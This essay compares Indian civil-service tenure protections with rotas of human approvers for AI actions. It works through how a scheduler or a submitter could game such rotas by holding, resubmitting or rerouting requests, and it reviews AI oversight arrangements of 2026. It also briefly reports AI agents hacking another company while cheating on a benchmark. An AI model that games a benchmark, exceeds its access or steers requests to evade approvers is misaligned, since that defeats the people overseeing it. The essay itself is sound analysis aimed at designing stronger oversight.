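The protections for IAS officers differ in the same way. A tribunal binds a chief minister because it can cancel his order and he can't transfer its members. A board of his own subordinates, a written reason that nobody checks and an annual report that leads to no penalty add paperwork but don't limit his choices. The two-year minimum tenure has force only when someone outside the government enforces it, and a posted rota also needs an outside enforcer.

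Outside checks may not need heavy penalties to work. The surveyors who posed as crime victims told the police afterwards who they were and promised not to report the results to their superiors. Each visit still made the station about 22 percentage points more likely to register the next false complaint. A similar check on the rota would be simple, because the constables know whether they worked the duty on the list, but someone the chief does not control would have to ask them.

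## Who would control a rota of AI approvers

An AI approver is a person who must sign off on an AI system's proposed action or decision before it can take effect. An insurer might let an AI system assess claims but have an employee approve each rejection. A software company might let AI agents, which carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision, rewrite its security code but have an engineer approve each change. If the same few people approve everything, the organisation may decide to rotate them, and somebody then has to draw up the rota. In Rajasthan's police stations, the station chief drew up the rota, and he could post the required schedule on the wall and still assign duties as he liked.

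Neither the European Union's AI Act nor the accord that American AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026 requires a rota of approvers. The worry about who would control one therefore rests mainly on an analogy with civil servants, though a few months' experience with outside evaluators at two AI companies is also relevant.

### Why an organisation might rotate approvers

People who need approvals can capture approvers much as contractors capture officials. An engineer who needs twenty approvals a month soon learns which approver is lenient, and the two may start doing each other favours. Abbink's experiment suggests that this would happen less often if each request went to a random approver.

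An approver may also stop reading the requests. If an AI system has produced 500 sound requests in a row, she can save time by approving the next one unread, nearly always without consequence. A newcomer has not yet formed this habit, but also knows less about what a normal request looks like, and rotation does not reduce the amount there is to read.

Even expert reviewers can have too much material to check themselves. In July 2026, agents running on models made by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Researchers from two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, investigated, but they had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They considered the agents' judgement significantly worse than that of human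 researchers. An approver with a long queue would be tempted to delegate too, and then an AI system would be checking an AI system regardless of who was on the rota.

Spreading approvals among many people also has a political purpose. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could help a small group seize power, because the group would no longer need many people to cooperate. Kenya's presidents had to find officers who were willing to intimidate opponents. A president whose AI systems did that work would need only the people who approved the systems' actions. If the same three people always gave approval, he would have to win over only them.

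These are good reasons for rotation, but a scheduler can also use them as excuses. A manager who wants to get rid of a stubborn approver can always say that she has been in the job long enough to form ties or bad habits.

### What the scheduler decides

Someone has to choose the pool of approvers. This choice attracts little suspicion, since any organisation must pick people who understand the work, but it limits every later safeguard. If everyone in the pool would approve a doubtful request, choosing fairly among them won't stop it.

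The scheduler can also choose which approver handles a particular request. He can do this openly, by sending the request to the approver he wants, or he can leave the rota alone and hold the request until that approver comes on duty. Holding is harder to detect, because the approvers he avoids never receive the request and so never refuse it.

The scheduler may also take approvers who refuse requests off the rota. He can cite workload, a reorganisation or the benefits of rotation instead of presenting this as a punishment. Removing a strict approver makes every later request easier to pass, whereas choosing who reviews a particular request affects only that request.

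Finally, someone decides what job an approver gets next. The threat condition that applied to land officers applies to her too, so she approves a request if she expects to lose less by approving it than by refusing. A manager who decides her next job can therefore influence her even if he has no say over the rota and a lottery assigns her the request.

In a small firm, one manager may make all four decisions. A large organisation might divide them, so that the personnel department picks the pool, software assigns the requests and line managers decide on promotions. This makes it harder for one person to control the outcome. But where software assigns the requests, anyone who can change its settings is also a scheduler. That person may be a junior engineer whom nobody thinks of as having power over approvals.

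### Twelve approvers and one doubtful request

Suppose an organisation has 12 approvers, of whom four would pass a doubtful request and eight would refuse it. The scheduler wants it passed, and he knows from earlier decisions who would pass it. The table uses these invented numbers to show how much each power would help him.

| How the organisation handles the request | Chance that it passes |
|---|---|
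| One approver, drawn at random | 33% |
| One approver, whom the scheduler picks | 100% |
| One approver, but the scheduler can hold the request for up to three random draws | 75% |
| One approver, drawn at random after the scheduler drops four refusers | 50% |
| Two approvers, drawn at random, who must both agree | 9% |

In the third row, the scheduler can't choose anyone. Each day a lottery names the approver on duty, and nobody serves twice. If the first would refuse, he waits for the second, and if necessary for the third. He fails only if all three would refuse, and the chance of that is

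8/12 × 7/11 × 6/10 ≈ 0.25.

So he succeeds about three times in four. Even one extra draw would raise his chance from 33% to 58%. A fair lottery therefore gives little protection if the scheduler controls when requests go to it.

The same arithmetic applies if the organisation lets people resubmit a refused request to a new approver. An AI agent that files its own requests might resubmit them much faster than a person. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark, so an agent may not stop at the first refusal.

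A second sign-off cuts the chance of approval from 4 in 12 to 1 in 11, because the second approver passes the request with a chance of only 3 in 11 once the first has passed it. But the scheduler's other powers also weaken this safeguard. His chance of success rises to about 27% if he can hold the request for up to three pairs of different people, or if he picks one approver and a lottery picks the other. If he picks both, he always succeeds.

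The figure of 1 in 11 also holds only if the second approver decides independently. If the second copies the first half the time, the chance rises to about 21%, so neither should see the other's answer before answering. Requiring two sign-offs also stops more good requests. If each approver wrongly refuses 5% of them, the two together will refuse nearly 10%. An organisation might therefore require a second sign-off only for requests that could do serious harm, but whoever classifies the requests would then have some control over the result.

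Dropping four refusers leaves eight approvers, four of whom would pass the request, so the average chance of approval is 50%. If the organisation fills the empty places, the effect depends on who chooses the replacements. Replacements who resembled the original pool would lower the average chance to 44%. If the scheduler chose four who would pass the request, it would rise to 67%.

Real approvers are less predictable than these twelve. An approver may pass a doubtful request on Monday and refuse a similar one on Friday, so the scheduler would sometimes guess wrong. That would make picking or holding less useful to him, but only slightly if he has hundreds of earlier decisions to go by.

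### How far the comparison with civil servants goes

Indian politicians can use transfers as a threat because some postings are much better than others. Shifts on an approval rota are much alike, so a manager would hardly hurt an approver by moving her from Tuesdays to Thursdays. An engineer who approves code changes for half a day each week might even be glad to lose the duty.

Many approvers will also have good jobs open to them elsewhere, as the lawyers at the US Justice Department probably did. Suppose an engineer values her job at 100 and her best alternative at 90. She can lose at most 10 by refusing a request, so the threat of losing her job won't make her approve it if approving would leave her 20 worse off. A claims handler in a small town might also value his job at 100 but have an alternative worth only 50. He would approve the same request if he thought refusing carried more than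 a 40% chance of losing his job. Career pressure is therefore likely to be weak among AI researchers at a leading company and much stronger in ordinary offices, where AI systems may make far more of the decisions that affect the public.

Approvers are more exposed than Indian Administrative Service officers in one respect, though, because a private employer can usually dismiss them or cut their pay more easily. A fair rota will not reassure an approver who fears for her main job.

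In October 2026 OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its policies on handling sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI disputed this. Judging by the report, neither man seems to have been an approver, and an outsider can't tell whose account is right. But Balesni wrote that former colleagues were "afraid to speak", and if he is right, the dismissals affected people's behaviour whatever the reason for them. Those colleagues were in the same position as Ghanaian officials who believed that exposing misconduct would get them transferred.

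Good alternatives also make it easy for an approver to resign, which can help the scheduler. If the four strictest of the twelve approvers leave in disgust, the chance of passing the doubtful request rises to 50%, the same as if the scheduler had dropped them.

The scheduler of a rota has more power to select people than a chief minister has in the Indian civil service. A chief minister appoints a district officer for months, and she makes thousands of decisions in that time. He can't foresee all the cases that will matter to him, and an officer who obliges him in one may refuse in another. A scheduler can read a request before choosing the person who will make that one decision.

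The scheduler is also likely to know more about the approvers he chooses among than Kenyan presidents and Indian chief ministers knew about their civil servants, whom they judged by rough signs such as ethnicity and caste. An approval system normally records every decision, so the scheduler can look up how each approver handled similar requests.

Selection requires only the scheduler to behave badly. The four approvers who would pass the request may sincerely think it acceptable, and the eight who would refuse it may never learn that it existed. Nobody has threatened or bribed anyone, and no transfer order exists for a court to cancel. If each approver handles a hundred requests a year, sending one request to a different person still leaves the workload looking even.

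So an organisation that copied the Indian civil service's protections would guard against the lesser danger. Security of tenure would give some protection to an approver under pressure, but it would not help if a request never reached her.

### Who appoints AI overseers now

The EU's AI Act regulates human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which can include those that rank job applicants or assess whether someone should get credit. Under *Article 26* of the Act, the organisation using such a system, called the deployer, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Paragraph 3 also preserves the deployer's "freedom to organise its own resources and activities" for this purpose.

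These paragraphs leave the scheduling to the employer. They set conditions for who may oversee the system, but not for how the employer divides the work among qualified people or what happens to someone who refuses. The requirement of "authority" may offer some protection. An employee whom the company replaces whenever she objects arguably never had the authority the Act requires, but a court would have to accept that argument.

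The duties don't yet apply. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but amendments that took effect in July moved the start to 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, as The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) explains. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces the amended text, in which the wording on who assigns oversight is unchanged. Before the delay, the privacy professionals' association IAPP warned that companies tended to point to an organisational chart and assume that this satisfied the requirement. Such a chart doesn't show who received a given request or why.

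The Act goes further for some systems that identify people. Article 14, as quoted in Bluenote Logic's *Deployers's obligations*, requires at least two qualified people to confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, which is the second sign-off from the example. But the rule as quoted does not require the deployer to choose the two at random, so an organisation could still comply by picking two obliging employees.

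The United States has relied on voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Each company promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" (quoted in *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, The Western Journal, 2026) and to name an independent board committee to receive the auditors' reports.

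Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord creates no common government-appointed auditor and prescribes no single testing method. Each company can therefore choose its own auditors. These auditors would assess the company's controls, which could include an approval rota, but would not approve individual actions.

### What the embedded evaluators can show

Earlier that month, Anthropic and OpenAI had promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access much like an employee's. These "embedded evaluators" investigate and report but can't block an AI system's action, so they aren't approvers. Their agreements still show in detail how AI companies choose the people who oversee them.

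Anthropic went furthest with METR. By mid-October, six METR employees had offices at the company and about the same access as its own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly question.

But Anthropic chose METR, and it also decides how much access other evaluators get. It is developing three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in that tier, and Anthropic has said it will consider expanding SecureBio's access after its current review. A company has sensible reasons to start with a trial, especially when it is sharing confidential information with outsiders. Still, an evaluator that wants more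 access depends on the company it is reviewing, much as an Indian officer who wants an important post depends on the chief minister.

OpenAI's arrangements give it more control over individuals. On 16 November it announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms for that nonprofit. Each Transluce employee who takes part needs OpenAI's approval, and OpenAI may screen them for problems with security, confidentiality or conflicts of interest. OpenAI also decides whether to grant any requests for more access during the six-week pilot. The two organisations intend to carry out a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details.

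Mother Jones reports that OpenAI will also select which of its employees Apollo's team can speak to. The team will find it hard to publish what it learns in those conversations without OpenAI's help, because Apollo's terms require either formal confirmation from OpenAI or independent proof (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*).

Each of these powers has a legitimate use. A company should keep out an evaluator who has just accepted a job with a competitor. Transluce does not report that OpenAI has turned anyone away, but OpenAI could use conflict-of-interest screening as a pretext for rejecting a persistent critic. To tell a real conflict from a pretext, someone would need to know whom OpenAI had rejected and on what evidence.

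Money is part of the problem, and evaluators and companies have handled it differently. Transluce accepts no payment for its pilot. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. Yet it pays directly for the work of Accenture, a consulting firm with which it already runs a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide. In an open letter, a group of evaluators objected to embedded evaluators having other significant business with the companies they assess.

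An unpaid evaluator still needs access, which only the company can grant. The Hugging Face investigation is the clearest evidence that this matters. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that METR and Redwood said the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents affected their judgement calls when drafting, editing and redacting their report. They also changed its structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments.

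They stood by their findings, praised the access OpenAI eventually gave them and said that nothing else important to their conclusions was missing, so this does not mean that they hid anything. They were worried about whether any developer would invite evaluators in future, as well as about their own prospects. But what the companies might do next had affected how they wrote, without anyone having to threaten them. They acknowledged this publicly, whereas civil servants rarely admit that a possible transfer has influenced their work.

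Reuters reports that AI companies have also discussed barring an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. That would protect trade secrets but leave each evaluator more dependent on a single company.

In these agreements, the company being checked usually decides who checks it and how much they see. Several AI safety researchers told NPR that OpenAI's programme fell far short of its promise (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). The programmes are voluntary and only a few months old, and better terms may follow. For now, a company that set up a rota of approvers would probably also want to run it.

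This debate has touched on rotating overseers only in passing. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag (*Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*) that large banks get teams of resident examiners and rotating staff, while Anthropic has six evaluators. His main complaint was about the number of evaluators, and it applies to approvers too, because a rota needs enough qualified people. If only six people understand the requests, losing even one makes a noticeable difference.

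### Drawing the approver after submission

The simplest rota is a published list that assigns each day to one approver. Approvers can check whether the scheduler is following it, but the list also lets anyone with a doubtful request look up when a lenient approver is on duty. If the twelve approvers in the example each take a day in turn, nobody has to wait more than eight days for one of the four lenient approvers, so a submitter who can wait that long will always succeed.

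An organisation can prevent this by drawing the approver only after someone submits the request. It should hold the draw immediately, to prevent delay, and treat the result as final. If submitters can withdraw a request once they learn who will decide it, or change a few words and try again, they get the same extra draws as a scheduler who delays the request. A revised request should therefore return to the approver who refused the original. The organisation can still publish each draw afterwards, so that approvers can check it without submitters learning in advance who will decide their requests.

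Whoever maintains the list of available approvers could still influence the draw. Suppose a manager sends six of the eight strict approvers on a training course and submits a request that afternoon. Four of the six remaining approvers would pass it, so his chance of approval is 67%, even though the draw is fair. The person who runs the software could do more damage by repeating the draw until he likes the result, unless someone independent keeps a record of the first one. A submitter might also split a large request into several small ones that look harmless, or describe it as a kind of action that needs no approval.

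### Fixed terms

A fixed term stops the scheduler from dropping an approver as soon as she refuses an approval. It works best if she can't serve a second term, because an approver who hopes for renewal has a reason to please whoever grants it. Transluce's plan for a fuller assessment after its six-week pilot creates this sort of incentive, even if neither side intends it.

Shorter terms give approvers less time to form bad habits, but they give the scheduler more appointments to make. With twelve approvers, he makes 12 appointments a year on one-year terms and 48 on three-month terms. Even on one-year terms, he could fill the whole pool with lenient people within a year. An organisation could limit this by drawing new approvers by lot from everyone qualified, though someone would still have to decide what counts as qualified.

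Like India's two-year minimum, a fixed term also doesn't settle what happens to an approver afterwards. An organisation could guarantee her old job back, but her manager might still give her dull work or pass her over for promotion. Rewards are a danger too, such as a well-paid job for an outside approver who has been helpful. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists "cool off periods" among its protocols for evaluators. Barring approvers from certain jobs for a time would make it harder to reward them this way, but it would also leave them fewer alternatives if they fell out with their employer.

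### Removal by a separate body

Some approvers will have to be removed before their terms end, perhaps for approving everything without reading it or for refusing everything to avoid blame. If the scheduler can't remove them, somebody else must be able to, and an organisation could require a separate body to find a specific cause first.

Haryana's civil services board gave one stock reason for 120 early transfers, which shows how little such a body does when its members work under the person it is supposed to restrain. A committee of managers who report to the scheduler would probably do no better. The independent board committees in the White House accord might do better if they were willing to consider individual cases. OpenAI already has a similar arrangement for evaluators. Transluce can take disputes over access and redactions to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's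 board, and can raise concerns with it directly if other channels fail. Whoever appoints the members of such a committee could still shape its decisions.

The scheduler might also control the evidence. Suppose all twelve approvers make mistakes in 5% of their decisions. If he audits 100 decisions by a strict approver and none by a lenient one, he will find about five mistakes, all of them hers. The committee may then remove her in good faith. It should therefore examine the same number of decisions from each approver, chosen at random.

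Suspensions need the same protection. A manager who can suspend four strict approvers "pending an investigation" can raise his chance of passing the request to 50% until the investigation ends, even if the committee later clears all four.

### A log of substitutions

Approvers need substitutes when they fall ill, take holidays or have a personal interest in a request, and this need could undo all the other rules. A scheduler who names the substitute himself needs only one absence to put a lenient approver in charge. He gains less if a second lottery picks the substitute. But if he can find a reason to replace the first approver whenever she is strict, his chance of getting a lenient one still rises from 33% to 58%.

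A log should record which approver the lottery drew, who replaced her, who asked for the change and why. "Operational needs" would be as useless a reason as "public interest" was in Haryana. If the reason is specific, such as illness, someone outside the scheduler's control can ask the approver whether she was ill that day. The log should also include requests that someone held back or withdrew, because a record of substitutions would miss them.

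The evaluators have negotiated a modest version of this. Transluce will publish what access it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) uses the term "meta-transparency" for Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work. Such publicity can embarrass a company, but it doesn't give the evaluator the missing documents.

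The scheduler shouldn't keep the log, because whoever keeps it could leave things out. Perhaps the scheduler shouldn't be able to read all of it either. An auditor could use a full record of decisions to check whether doubtful requests went to lenient approvers, but the scheduler could use the same record to find out who the lenient approvers are. A separate body could hold the names and give the scheduler only the information needed to keep the rota staffed.

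A log makes repeated steering of the rota easy to detect. If ten doubtful requests in a year all went to the four lenient approvers, the chance of that in a fair draw would be about 1 in 59,000. With only one such request, the chance would be 1 in 3, so nobody could conclude anything from it. Someone who wants to push through a single action that can't be undone, such as copying a company's most powerful model to an outside server, needs to steer the rota only once. For such requests, someone the scheduler can't replace would have to check the draw before the action takes effect.
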